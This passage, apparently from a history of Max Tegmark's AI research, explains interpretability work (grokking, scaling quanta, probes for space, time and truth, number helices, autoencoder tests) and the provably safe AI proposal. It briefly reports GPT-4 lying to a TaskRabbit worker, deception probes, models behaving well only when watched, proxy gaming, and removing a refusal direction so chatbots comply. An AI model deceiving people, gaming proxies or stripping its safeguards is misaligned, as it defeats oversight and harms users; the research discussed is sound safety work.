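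This agreement is weak support. The margin of error covers any α from about 0.04 to 0.44, so the result would be consistent with loss falling by anywhere from 3 to 26 percent with each doubling in model size. When Tegmark and his coauthors tried the method on their artificial task, where they knew the slope was −1.4, it gave about −1.1. They wrote that their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces, and that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation.

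### Uptake among machine learning researchers

In 2023, *Omnigrok* appeared at ICLR and the quantization model at NeurIPS, two of the field's main conferences. Researchers are still studying delayed learning and scaling laws in 2026, though mostly not in the group's framing.

Grokking has become a small subfield. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026), an audit of how researchers measure it, cites *Omnigrok* and more than fifteen other papers on the subject. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) cites both of the group's papers along with rival explanations, one based on how efficiently competing circuits use their weights and another on a change in how the network learns. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) cites reports of grokking in models that aren't neural networks, so the size of a network's weights is unlikely to fully explain it. Nanda's paper has become the standard example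 in interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a short history of that field by Barez, Wu and colleagues, cites it for modular arithmetic. OpenAI's paper would probably have set off much of this research even without Tegmark's group.

The quantization model has a stronger claim to influence, because others have extended it and argued with it:

- *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) builds on it but suggests that networks learn many quanta gradually and in parallel.
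- *Understanding Artificial Neural Network's Behavior from Neuron Activation Perspective* (2024) calls discrete quanta counterintuitive and criticizes the assumed power law.
- *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the model predicts the effect of network size well but usually underestimates the effect of longer training, as it did on the artificial task.
- *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to derive a single law for network size and data, which the 2023 paper had treated as separate limits.

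The last of these is the best sign of uptake, because it applies the theory to a practical problem, how to train when text is scarce. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), a paper on language model design, also cites the original paper, a 2026 essay by Michaud on the same hypothesis, and Nam and colleagues' exact mathematical solution of the artificial task, presented at NeurIPS in 2024.

Researchers haven't settled on quanta as the explanation for scaling laws. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) derives a scaling law from word frequencies, by way of vocabulary growth and the entropy of text, without assuming a list of skills. If several theories produce the same smooth curve, the curve can't show which one is right, so evidence for quanta has to come from inside the networks, where the 2023 measurements were least precise.

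### What it offers AI safety

The researchers were explicit about their safety motive. Liu and colleagues ended their paper by hoping that such theories would make models more transparent and predictable, which they called crucial to keeping advanced AI safe. Nanda and colleagues worried about dangerous behavior that appears abruptly as models grow, and wanted measurements that would give early warning. Michaud and colleagues suggested forecasting an ability by estimating how often it would help predict the training text. They also hoped researchers might list a network's quanta, translate them into something like code, and run the code instead of the network, which would apply Tegmark's idea of "intelligible intelligence" to language models.

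None of these papers forecasts a dangerous ability in a real language model or makes such a model safer. Nanda's early-warning measurements depended on already knowing the algorithm, which is possible for addition but not yet for most of what a large model does. Forecasting from quanta would require knowing how often a skill such as deception helps to predict the next word, which nobody can reliably count. The work is basic science that might eventually help with safety. Its most useful result so far is a warning to evaluators that a network can be building a new ability long before its test scores change.

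## 2023–2026: what language models represent internally

The networks in the grokking papers learned one kind of sum, using a rule the researchers knew in advance. Language models are trained on a large part of the internet, and nobody has a list of what they have learned. In October 2023 Tegmark published two papers, each with one younger coauthor, that searched these models for things people can check: where a place is, when something happened, and whether a statement is true.

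Both papers study a language model's activations, the lists of several thousand numbers it computes for each word or piece of a word. Each layer reads these lists and adds its output to them. By the middle layers, the list for the last word of "Caspian Sea" depends on much of what the model learned about that sea in training.

### A map in the activations

For *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee, then a doctoral student at MIT, and Tegmark collected about 187,000 names, each with a known location or date. Three of their six datasets cover places in the world, the United States and New York City. The others cover the years historical figures died, the release dates of songs, films and books, and the dates of New York Times headlines. Gurnee and Tegmark ran every name through Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta, and saved the activations for the last piece of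 the name. They then tried to calculate the location or date from the activations alone.

They used a linear probe, a standard tool that Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio had applied to neural networks in 2016. Put the activations in a table A, with a row for each name, and the true coordinates in a table Y. The probe is a table of weights W, and its predictions are AW, so each predicted latitude is a weighted sum of activations. The best weights make

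‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

as small as possible. The first term is the prediction error. The second grows with the weights and discourages the probe from memorizing names, which it could easily do with thousands of weights per coordinate. The solution takes one step:

W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY,

where I is a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Suppose there is only one activation, which is 1 for one name and 2 for another, and the target values are 10 and 20. Then AᵀA is 1² + 2² = 5, and AᵀY is 1 × 10 + 2 × 20 = 50. With λ = 0 the weight is 10, which fits perfectly. With λ = 5 it shrinks to 5.

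Gurnee and Tegmark scored the probes on names that were not used to fit them. The score, R², is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for, so a perfect score is 1.

| Dataset | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| United States | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| New York City | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Deaths of historical figures | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
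| Songs, films and books | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Headlines | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Accuracy rose smoothly through the first half of the layers and then leveled off. The table gives results 60 percent of the way through each model. The smaller Pythia models did much worse, probably because EleutherAI trained them on 300 billion tokens, while Meta trained Llama-2 on 2 trillion. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network, which can fit curves, barely improved accuracy. The model's information about latitude therefore lies roughly along a straight line in activation space.

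### Whether the model uses the map

A probe can read information out of a network, but that doesn't show that the network uses the information, and the probe may even have supplied some of it. If a model recorded only which country each place is in, a probe could learn one location for each country and still score well on a world map, even though it would put Lyon and Marseille at the same point in the middle of France.

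Gurnee and Tegmark raised this problem and tested for it by leaving one country at a time out of the probe's training data. On an error measure where random guessing scores 0.5, the largest model's average error on places in the missing country was 0.164, compared with 0.071 when the probe had trained on other places there. The probe put the missing countries in roughly the right direction from the rest but in the wrong spot. They called this weak evidence that the model has real coordinates and that the probe memorizes how to convert them into degrees.

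Researchers have to change something inside a model and see whether the output changes to find out whether the model uses it. Gurnee and Tegmark looked for individual neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe's. One neuron in the smallest Llama-2 tracked the release dates of songs, films and books with a correlation of 0.77. They gave the model sentences saying that a famous song, film or book "was written in 19" and held that neuron at a series of fixed values. For all three works, changing the value changed the decade the model rated most likely. When they switched off a neuron that tracked location, the model's predictions worsened most at words such as "Europe" in a sentence calling Mount Etna one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe.

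These tests covered a handful of units in one model, but other groups soon went further. Late in 2023 Yida Chen and colleagues changed the spatial information inside older, smaller language models and found that this affected both next-word prediction and a task that required geography. In 2024 Benjamin Heinzerling and Kentaro Inui pushed activations along a "birth year" direction and got models to give the philosopher Karl Popper later and later birth years. There is now good evidence that models use such directions to state facts. It is much less clear whether they also reason with them, as a person plans a route with a map. Gurnee and Tegmark claimed only to have found "basic ingredients of a world model".

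### A direction for truth

The companion paper had a more obvious use in safety. Before GPT-4 lied to the TaskRabbit worker, it wrote in its private notes that it should make up an excuse. If researchers could tell from a model's activations whether it represents a statement as true, they could catch such lies without relying on what it writes.

Collin Burns and colleagues at Berkeley found a candidate truth direction in 2022, but critics showed that such probes could fail on statements containing the word "not". In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks, then at Northeastern University, and Tegmark therefore began with statements that were clearly true or false, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" or "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They found that the period at the end of a sentence was a good place to look for a truth direction, because the model seems to gather information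 about the whole statement there.

Their method is subtraction. Average the activations for the true statements, average those for the false ones, and take the difference:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻.

If two activations average 3 and 1 for true statements, and 1 and 1 for false ones, subtracting the false averages from the true ones gives the direction (2, 0). Adding this direction to the average false statement gives the average true one. The usual method, logistic regression, finds the boundary that best separates the two groups, and it will tilt that boundary to avoid interference from an unrelated feature. The resulting classifier may be excellent and still give the wrong direction. A corrected version of the subtraction, for new statements of the same kind, is a technique Ronald Fisher published in 1936.

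In the larger models, the directions separating true from false statements carried over well to new topics. Probes trained only on number comparisons correctly classified more than 95 percent of statements about the meanings of Spanish words. Negation was harder. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction for statements about cities was roughly at right angles to the direction for the same statements with "not" added. True and false statements using "larger than" and "smaller than" separated in opposite directions in that model, but in the same direction in the 70-billion-parameter model.

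Marks and Tegmark suggested that smaller models represent something cruder than truth, such as whether two things go together. Beijing and China go together in both "Beijing is in China", which is true, and "Beijing is not in China", which is false. Training probes on statements and their opposites cancels much of this effect. Marks and Tegmark also ruled out that the probes were only measuring how likely a text is. Among negated statements about Spanish words, the model usually assigned lower probabilities to the true ones, with a correlation of −0.89 between truth and probability.

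They then tried to change the model's verdict. They showed it two labeled examples and a new statement about a Spanish word, and asked whether the new statement was true. When the statement was false, they added the truth direction to its activations before the model answered. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model called the false statement true as confidently as it would a true one. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding a direction found from statements about cities scored 0.85, and subtracting it from the activations of true statements scored 0.97. A direction found by logistic regression on the same data scored 0.33 and 0.52.

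Readers should be cautious about these numbers. A direction taken from text that was merely likely or unlikely, rather than true or false, still scored 0.70 and 0.54, even though it was poor at separating true from false statements on other topics. This may be because true statements about Spanish words are also very likely text. But the result means that a direction can flip the model's verdict without representing truth. Marks and Tegmark also conceded that simple facts can't separate "true" from "commonly believed", and that they had studied only Llama-2.

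In 2024, Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler explained the trouble with negation by finding two directions in several families of models. One marks truth whether or not a statement contains "not", and the other reverses when it does. The same year, Andy Arditi and colleagues subtracted averages to find a direction for refusing harmful requests in 13 open chatbots. Removing that direction made the chatbots comply, so attackers can also use the technique.

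In 2025 Apollo Research, a British organization that tests AI systems for deception, trained linear probes on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. When set to flag 1 percent of ordinary conversations, the probes caught 95 to 99 percent of the deceptive answers in the tests. Apollo still judged this insufficient as a defense. A probe that works on lies staged by researchers might miss those of a more capable system that has learned to hide them, and nobody has a collection of such lies to test on.

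### Days of the week on a circle

The way models represent latitude and truth fits the linear representation hypothesis. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) describes this hypothesis as the most prominent proposal for unifying the field's methods. In the hypothesis's simplest form, a model gives each concept its own direction, and an activation is the sum of the directions for the few concepts present. Tegmark's next paper on the subject challenged part of this idea.

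The days of the week fit better on a circle than on a line. A line from Monday to Sunday puts those two days farthest apart, although one follows the other. A circle puts every day next to its neighbors, but it takes two dimensions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) investigated whether language models contain such two-dimensional features. Joshua Engels was a student at MIT, Gurnee was a coauthor, and Tegmark was listed last, the place that machine learning papers usually give to the senior researcher.

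They needed a definition because any two concepts can be paired to make a two-dimensional feature. They called a feature reducible if, after a rotation, it splits into two parts that are statistically independent, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude are roughly independent, so a point on a map reduces to two separate numbers. Dog breeds reduce in the second way, because a dog has only one breed. A circle reduces in neither way. However it is rotated, knowing a point's horizontal position narrows down its vertical position.

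Engels and his coauthors searched for such features with sparse autoencoders. These address a problem Anthropic researchers had described in 2022: a model seems to represent many more concepts than it has numbers in its activations, so a single unit may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation as a sum of items from a large learned dictionary. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes each item used, so the sum includes only a few. In 2023, Anthropic and a separate group that included Hoagy Cunningham had shown that many of the items correspond to concepts people recognize.

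An autoencoder tends to represent a circle with many items that lie in the same plane, so the researchers grouped items that pointed in similar directions and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, they found the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century, each arranged in order around a circle. All three ranked in the top 30 of 1,000 groups on the researchers' test for features that can't be reduced to simpler ones. They found few others that they could interpret, and didn't know whether more existed.

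They then asked the models 49 questions about weekdays, such as what day is two days from Monday, and 144 similar questions about months. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, two newer open models, answered 31 and 29 of the weekday questions correctly, and 125 and 143 of the month questions. GPT-2 got 8 and 10, about what guessing would give. GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the task, which illustrates the old objection that a probe can find information a model doesn't use.

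In the two models that could answer, the researchers moved the activation to another day's point on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about the other day. They concluded that the circles are "the fundamental unit of computation" for such questions. They reported that a phrase such as "very early on Monday" moved the activation toward Sunday, as if the circle represented time continuously.

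Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested that last claim and found little support for it. They gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences with seven days and 22 clock times. The time of day moved the activation along the circle by at most 6 degrees, although neighboring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and unrelated words such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Pushing activations partway toward the next day hardly changed the hour the model predicted, while pushing them in a direction off the circle changed it by one or two hours. In nearly 33,000 snippets of web text ending in a weekday, the activations formed seven clusters with empty gaps between them. The days do lie in a circle, as Engels and his coauthors found, but they seem to be seven separate points.

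### Adding by rotation

Language models represent numbers on circles too, and Subhash Kantamneni, another MIT researcher, studied how they use these circles. To see how a circle can be used to add 7 and 5, picture a dial with ten marks spaced 36° apart, where 7 is at 252° and 5 is at 180°. The angles add up to 432°, which is one full turn plus 72°, and the mark at 72° is 2, the last digit of 12.

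The dial loses the 10, so a model needs other information as well. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed that models represent a number a by its size together with its position on dials of 2, 5, 10 and 100 marks. As a formula, the activation is a fixed table of weights multiplied by the list

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

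With a single dial, this traces a helix, like a spiral staircase. The dial with 100 marks gives the answer 12 by itself, at 43.2°, but its marks are only 3.6° apart, so a small error would produce 11 or 13. The coarser dials help rule those out.

They tested the idea on the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in three open models, which answered 77 to 98 percent of them correctly. To see whether the helix contained the information a model needs, they ran the model on one sum, replaced the activation of the first number with the helix formula's version of a different number, and measured how far the model's output shifted toward the new answer. Replacing the complete activation scored 8.34. The helix, which uses nine numbers, scored 7.21, and nine numbers chosen by a standard data compression method scored 6.13. A polynomial with the same number of terms scored 3.09.

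In GPT-J, the model studied most closely, a few parts in layers 9 to 14 copy the helices for the two numbers to the end of the question. Layers 14 to 18 combine them into the helix for the sum, and later layers turn that into an answer. But the helix did worse than plain compression on dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving a small equation, so it doesn't capture everything models represent about numbers.

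Much of this was already known separately. Tegmark's own group had found circles in small networks that learned to add, Nanda's team had worked out how such a network uses rotations to add, and other researchers had found similar wave patterns in GPT-2. Kantamneni and Tegmark connected these findings in language models not built for arithmetic. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues proposed a rival account in 2024, in which models use many separate rules of thumb, each favoring answers in some range or with some remainder. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a rule that favors answers ending in 2 can be understood as reading a position on a circle that repeats every ten numbers.

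In March 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once, one for the rough size of the answer and one for its last digit. That fits the division into a line and a circle, but Anthropic described the last-digit step as something like a table lookup, which is different from rotation.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), subtitled "Llama uses Base-10 Addition to Reason About Cyclic Concepts", connected the work on weekdays with the work on addition. It traced ordinary sums and questions about hours, months and weekdays to a shared set of 28 neurons. On this account, when the model is asked which day comes three days after Saturday, it treats Saturday as 6, adds 3 to get 9, and only then converts 9 to Tuesday. The circle of days would supply the 6 but not do the addition. This would also explain why, in the 2024 results, models that handled months almost perfectly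 failed on the same kind of problem written as "5 + 3 (mod 7)". Changing the circle changes the answer whether the circle does the addition or only supplies the starting number, so the experiments by Engels and his coauthors couldn't distinguish the two explanations.

### Are sparse autoencoders useful?

By early 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had invested in sparse autoencoders, and their researchers had published many dictionary items that looked meaningful. Nobody knew the true list of concepts in a model, so nobody could check how good the dictionaries were. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) suggested judging them by whether they helped with a practical task. Kantamneni and Engels wrote the paper with Tegmark, Senthooran Rajamanoharan of Google DeepMind and Nanda, who by then led DeepMind's interpretability team.

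For the probing task, they collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a news story is on a certain subject. For the autoencoder method, they picked the dictionary items whose activity differed most between the "yes" and "no" texts and trained a simple classifier on those. The competing methods worked on the raw activations and included logistic regression, logistic regression on compressed data, comparison with the nearest examples, decision trees and a small neural network.

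Comparing the best result of each method would favor whichever side had more attempts, so the researchers imagined a practitioner who tries every available method, keeps the one that does best on a validation set, and then uses it on new data. They asked whether this practitioner gains anything from having autoencoders among the choices. They expected autoencoders to help when data were scarce, one answer was much rarer than the other, some labels were wrong, or the new texts differed from those used in training, because a dictionary of meaningful concepts should help most when other information is limited.

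Autoencoders performed best on some individual datasets, but adding them to the available methods gave no reliable improvement in any of the four cases. They had seemed promising for spotting mislabeled data and misleading patterns in a dataset, until the researchers got similar results with simple probes. Engels and Tegmark had relied on autoencoders to find the weekday circle a year earlier, so they had no obvious reason to want this outcome.

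The test does favor raw activations in one respect, because a researcher who already has labeled examples of a concept doesn't need a dictionary to discover it. Researchers found the weekday circle without such labels, and the negative result has little bearing on that kind of search. It is strong evidence against using autoencoders to monitor a model for a known danger, one of the main things laboratories wanted from them.

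In March 2025 Nanda's team at DeepMind also published negative results. Plain linear probes had detected harmful requests better than autoencoders, even when the kind of request was absent from the training data, and the team said it would make research on autoencoders a lower priority. Two DeepMind researchers had co-written the February paper, so its findings and the team's weren't independent. Anthropic, which had been working on dictionaries for longer, continued to build on them. Its study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, published the same month, used transcoders, which are similar to autoencoders but imitate what a layer does instead of rebuilding its activations.

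### Interpretability in 2026

Researchers now call this field mechanistic interpretability, and it is much larger than in 2023. Barez and colleagues, in a review with Bengio among its senior advisers, count the linear representation hypothesis among the field's core hypotheses. They list several known failures of sparse autoencoders: items that never activate, duplicates, general concepts absorbed by more specific ones, and dictionaries that change when training is repeated from a different random start. They still devote long sections to autoencoders and their descendants, so researchers have hardly abandoned them.

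Barez and his coauthors also distinguish a "pragmatic" approach, which judges methods by how well they work on practical safety tasks, from an "ambitious" one, which aims at complete understanding. The autoencoder test belongs to the pragmatic approach, while Tegmark's hope of extracting whole programs from networks belongs to the ambitious one. Engels and his coauthors presented their circles as a step toward finding the variables of such programs.

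Researchers rely most on the simplest results from Tegmark's group. Linear probes and subtracting average activations are everyday tools, although neither began with the group. Gupta and her coauthors call the ring of weekdays "the canonical example" of a concept that takes more than one dimension, though they dispute what it means. They also cite the work on space and time for showing that real geography can be recovered from activations. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, name the number helix as an example of research on arithmetic, but when they needed a real arithmetic mechanism for a test, they chose another group's account of how Llama 3 adds three numbers. Barez's review opens with a history in which the landmark findings on language models and arithmetic come from other groups.

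Several recent papers question the foundations of this research. Zhang and McCoy note that a plain sum of concepts can't distinguish the sequence 2, 1, 7 from 2, 7, 1. They propose that models attach each item to its position before summing, and show that ordinary linear probes would work in that case too, so a successful probe can't settle which theory is right. In *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), Ma and Wolfinger warn that some researchers never compared the shapes they found with those in random data. One published pattern also appears for meaningless sets of concepts. The best papers from Tegmark's group did include such comparisons. For example, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that a helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no effect on the model's answers.

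Explaining even one mechanism also takes people a long time, so some groups are using AI to do it. Khan and his coauthors gave language models 84 small networks whose workings the researchers already knew. The best model correctly described what the whole network did in 83 percent of cases, but descriptions of individual parts scored at most 0.59 out of 1. The models made most of their errors when testing their guesses rather than when forming them.

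Tegmark's part in this work is hard to isolate. He was the second of two authors on the papers about space and time, truth, and addition, and he was neither first nor last on the autoencoder test. The first authors, who usually do most of the experiments, were Gurnee, Marks, Engels and Kantamneni. The main tools came from elsewhere: the probes from academic machine learning, the idea of reverse-engineering networks from Chris Olah and his colleagues, and the autoencoders from Anthropic and independent researchers. The papers resemble Tegmark's earlier work in their physicist's expectation that a complicated system will contain a simple shape, and in their habit of writing down its formula.

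Barez and his coauthors examine whether any of this work makes AI safer. They say it isn't clear that current methods are suitable or sufficient for the failures that ordinary testing handles badly, such as a model that behaves well only while it is being watched. Probes for truth are the closest the group has come to a tool for that case, but so far they have been tested mainly on deception that researchers set up themselves.

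## 2023–2026: the proposal to build AI that can be proved safe

The pause letter of March 2023 asked AI companies to make their systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". That September, Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed a higher standard in *Provably safe systems*. They argued that people should run very capable AI only if they have a mathematical proof that it meets human-written requirements. In 2008, Omohundro had published an early version of Bostrom's argument about self-preservation and resources.

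The two called their paper a manifesto and subtitled it "the only path to controllable AGI". They thought the usual methods, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, were valuable but inadequate. Such training makes bad behavior rarer but doesn't rule it out, and an adversary needs only one remaining case. They wanted people to know that a system was safe before switching it on.

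### Why a simple checker can be enough

No AI, however capable, can prove a false theorem or do what is mathematically impossible. If a lock provably opens only for the right key, a superintelligence without the key can't open it.

The plan also depends on proofs being easier to check than to find. A formal proof is a string of symbols in which every step follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. Finding one can be extremely hard because the number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length, but checking one only requires a computer to apply the rules to each step in turn. The checker for Metamath, a system for writing mathematical proofs, is only 300 lines long, so a careful programmer can read all of it. A proof that passes can therefore be trusted no matter who found it, or why. Tegmark and Omohundro would let an untrusted AI write both a program and the proof that the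 program is safe, but never the checker, so that the proof would fail if the AI hid a flaw.

Tegmark and Steve Omohundro expected AI to become good at finding proofs, partly because it can break them into pieces. Suppose a proof requires 40 yes-or-no choices, which gives about a trillion combinations. An AI that can guess a useful halfway point has two searches of 20 choices each, or about two million combinations in total. By 2022 a Meta program could already prove 82.6 percent of a set of Metamath theorems without human help.

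Tegmark and Omohundro based their claim that provable safety is the only path to controllable AGI on Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. From this and the fact that computers have a finite number of states, they concluded that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful adversary may find.

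Gödel's theorem guarantees that a proof exists but doesn't limit its length. A proof might have to go through a machine's states one at a time, and a memory of just 300 bits has more possible states than the observable universe has atoms. A system could be safe even though nobody could write down the proof, and an adversary searching for a flaw would face the same enormous number of states. So the theorem doesn't rule out other paths to safety. The paper makes a stronger practical argument that without a proof, people have only evidence that a system is safe, and a clever adversary can manipulate evidence.

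### Proving that a program sorts a list

Suppose a company wants a program that sorts numbers, but its specification says only that the output must be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order. An AI could write that program and get it past the checker with a valid proof that it meets the specification.

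The company must also require the output to contain the same items as the input, and the wording matters. If the input is 3, 1, 3, four possible outputs do as follows:

| Output | In order? | Same values as the input? | Same items, counting repeats? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | Yes | No | No |
| 1, 2, 3 | Yes | No | No |
| 1, 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1, 3, 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the requirement in the last column, together with the one about order, forces the program to sort.

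A simple sorting program finds the smallest item and swaps it into first place, then finds the smallest remaining item and swaps it into second place, and so on. To prove that this works, one shows that after every pass the items placed so far are in order and none of them is larger than any remaining item. This is trivially true before the first pass, since the program hasn't placed anything. If it is true after one pass, it is still true after the next, because the program adds the smallest remaining item. After the last pass the whole list is in order. The program only swaps items, so it can't lose or add any.

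This proof covers lists of every length, which testing cannot do. Programmers call the repeated statement a loop invariant. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, a person or an AI writes the invariant next to the loop, and the verifier checks that it holds.

The corrected specification still covers only the output, so a program could satisfy it and take a century to finish, or send a copy of the list to a stranger. The proof rules out only the harms that people anticipated and wrote into the specification.

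### Code that carries its proof, and machines that demand it

Tegmark and Omohundro wanted software to come with a proof that it meets its specification, an idea they took from George Necula's 1998 thesis on proof-carrying code. Producing such software takes four steps: discovering a method that works, writing the specification, writing the code and proving that the code meets the specification. Machine learning already beats people at discovering methods for tasks such as translation. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted humans to keep control of the specification, with AI pointing out what they had missed. The hard parts are writing the code and the proof. People have done both for seL4, the core of an operating system, but only with enormous effort.

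A proof about one program doesn't help if someone can run a different one. The plan therefore needs what Tegmark and Omohundro call provably compliant hardware, which checks that an action is allowed before carrying it out. Such a chip would run only code that had a valid proof. To guard against an attacker opening it, the chip would have sensors that detect tampering and erase its secret keys.

One of their examples is a terrorist group that wants to use AI to make and release a deadly virus. The design software would not produce the virus without a proof that it was safe for humans. The chips would not run uncertified software instead, the DNA synthesis machine would not make the sequence, and the drones would not take off to spread it. An attacker would have to defeat all of these checks.

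They compared this to medicine, where a company must satisfy the US Food and Drug Administration before it can sell a drug. Under the proposal, the hardware would enforce the rule, and governments would require every maker of powerful chips to build in the check. This would require far more of governments than a six-month pause. Chips already in use have no such check, and a country that refused to join could keep making chips without it. The paper is mostly about what engineers could build, with little on how to get governments to agree.

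Tegmark and Omohundro also expected that the powerful systems people deployed would generally not be neural networks, which they thought too messy to verify. Networks would do the learning, and an AI would then turn what they had learned into ordinary code, either by writing the code directly or by examining a trained network from the inside.

### Extracting programs from small networks

Tegmark's group tested the second method on a small scale. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) built MIPS, a system that trains a recurrent network on examples of a task and then converts the network into a short Python program. A recurrent network reads a list one item at a time and carries a few numbers forward as memory.

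MIPS first looks for the smallest network that does the task perfectly. Many different settings of a network's weights produce exactly the same behavior, so MIPS then transforms the weights into a simpler equivalent set and rounds any that are within 0.01 of a whole number.

Next, MIPS looks for whole numbers hidden in the memory. Suppose one memory value is only ever 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 or 7.7. The gaps between these are all multiples of 1.5, so each value is 1.5 times a whole number plus 0.2, and the network is really storing 1, 2, 4 and 5. In other tasks the memory falls into clusters that stand for bits. Once MIPS has whole numbers or bits, it can list what the network does with every combination and search for the shortest formula that fits the list. For whole numbers it uses the brute-force search from AI Feynman.

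In the network that added binary numbers, the memory formed four clusters, one for each combination of the digit to write down and the carry. The program MIPS extracted uses the same method children learn for adding on paper. Michaud and his coauthors then wrote a proof by hand in Dafny that the program correctly adds binary numbers of any length.

They tried MIPS on 62 tasks, such as adding up the last few numbers in a list or telling whether the number of ones so far is odd. MIPS produced a perfect program for 32. GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI then described as its most capable model, solved 30 when asked to write a program from examples. MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo missed, GPT-4 Turbo solved 11 that MIPS missed, and neither solved the other 19.

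The comparison isn't fair to either side. GPT-4 Turbo saw one pair of short lists for each task and had three tries, while each network trained on thousands of examples at a time for at least 10,000 steps. But GPT-4 Turbo had learned from a huge amount of human-written code, and MIPS had learned from none. Michaud and his coauthors said the test could show only that MIPS can solve problems a language model can't, not that it outperforms one.

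They also left out any task that the networks failed to learn perfectly, so the 52 percent success rate applies only to algorithms a network had already learned. MIPS failed when the memory was too noisy to round, or when the network stored a continuous quantity, as it did when tracking which number in a list was most common. The largest memory any task needed was 81 numbers, compared with several thousand for each word in a large language model. They rightly called the work "merely a modest first attempt". It shows that fully automatic extraction is possible for tasks a programmer could code in a few minutes.

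### Guaranteed safe AI

In May 2024 Tegmark and Omohundro joined 15 others in a more careful version of the proposal. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, defined a family of methods with three components:

- A **world model** is a mathematical description of what would happen if the AI took a given action.
- A **safety specification** states mathematically which outcomes are acceptable, and how much risk of the others people will tolerate.
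- A **verifier** produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, showing that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

Unlike the sorting program, whose specification concerned only a list, a self-driving car needs a world model, because the same turn of the wheel can be safe on an empty road and deadly on a crowded one. Dalrymple and his coauthors suggest a specification made of ranked driving rules, and a world model that covers the car's machinery, the weather and the behavior of other road users. Because that model can't cover everything, the car would also monitor whether the model's assumptions still held. If they didn't, a backup system with a smaller set of core rules would take over.

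They ranked possible versions of each component by how much safety each would provide. The verifier's scale runs from 0, no quantitative guarantee, to 10, a proof short enough for people to read. Ad hoc testing ranks at 1 and standardized tests at 2. A strong guarantee needs at least level 8, where the verifier can report how much of the system's behavior it has not yet covered. To show why tests aren't enough, they pointed out that OpenAI had evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

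Bridges are a good precedent for the proposal. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Once engineers understood the theory better, the collapse rate fell below 0.4 percent per decade. But they achieved this with approximate models, safety margins and a lot of inspection, without proving that any bridge would stand.

The 2024 proposal is more flexible than the 2023 one. It accepts a limit on the probability of harm when absolute proof isn't available, and it allows the AI itself to remain a neural network that nobody understands, as long as the verifier can check its outputs.

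### The critics and the replies

Nora Ammann, one of the coauthors, answered the critics in early 2025 with *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She considered the most substantive criticisms to be an essay by Andrew Dickson and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic, *Formal Verification is Overrated*.

**Human harm is hard to specify.** Dalrymple and his coauthors raise this problem themselves with the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the person who gets it. A specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot *believes* is harmful, but that requires reading a model's beliefs reliably, and the truth probes from Tegmark's group are far from able to do this. Using an easily measured substitute for harm isn't safe either, because a capable system may find ways to satisfy the substitute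 and still do harm.

They reply that most approaches to AI safety have to state formally what the AI should do, so the difficulty isn't special to theirs. AI could also help, for instance by finding cases in which two proposed specifications give different results. And many useful specifications are easy to write, such as "nobody can log in without a valid password" or "this DNA machine can't make any virus on this list."

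A DNA machine that refuses everything on a fixed list is a reasonable engineering project. But Dalrymple and his coauthors also want a proof that, for any sequence, the risk of harmful use is below a set limit, which requires predicting what an unfamiliar molecule does in a human body. Hatfield-Dodds said this would take something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since biologists don't know what much of human RNA does. Dickson made the same point with a 2022 simulation, among the most advanced of its time, that covered one exceptionally simple cell for 20 minutes. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

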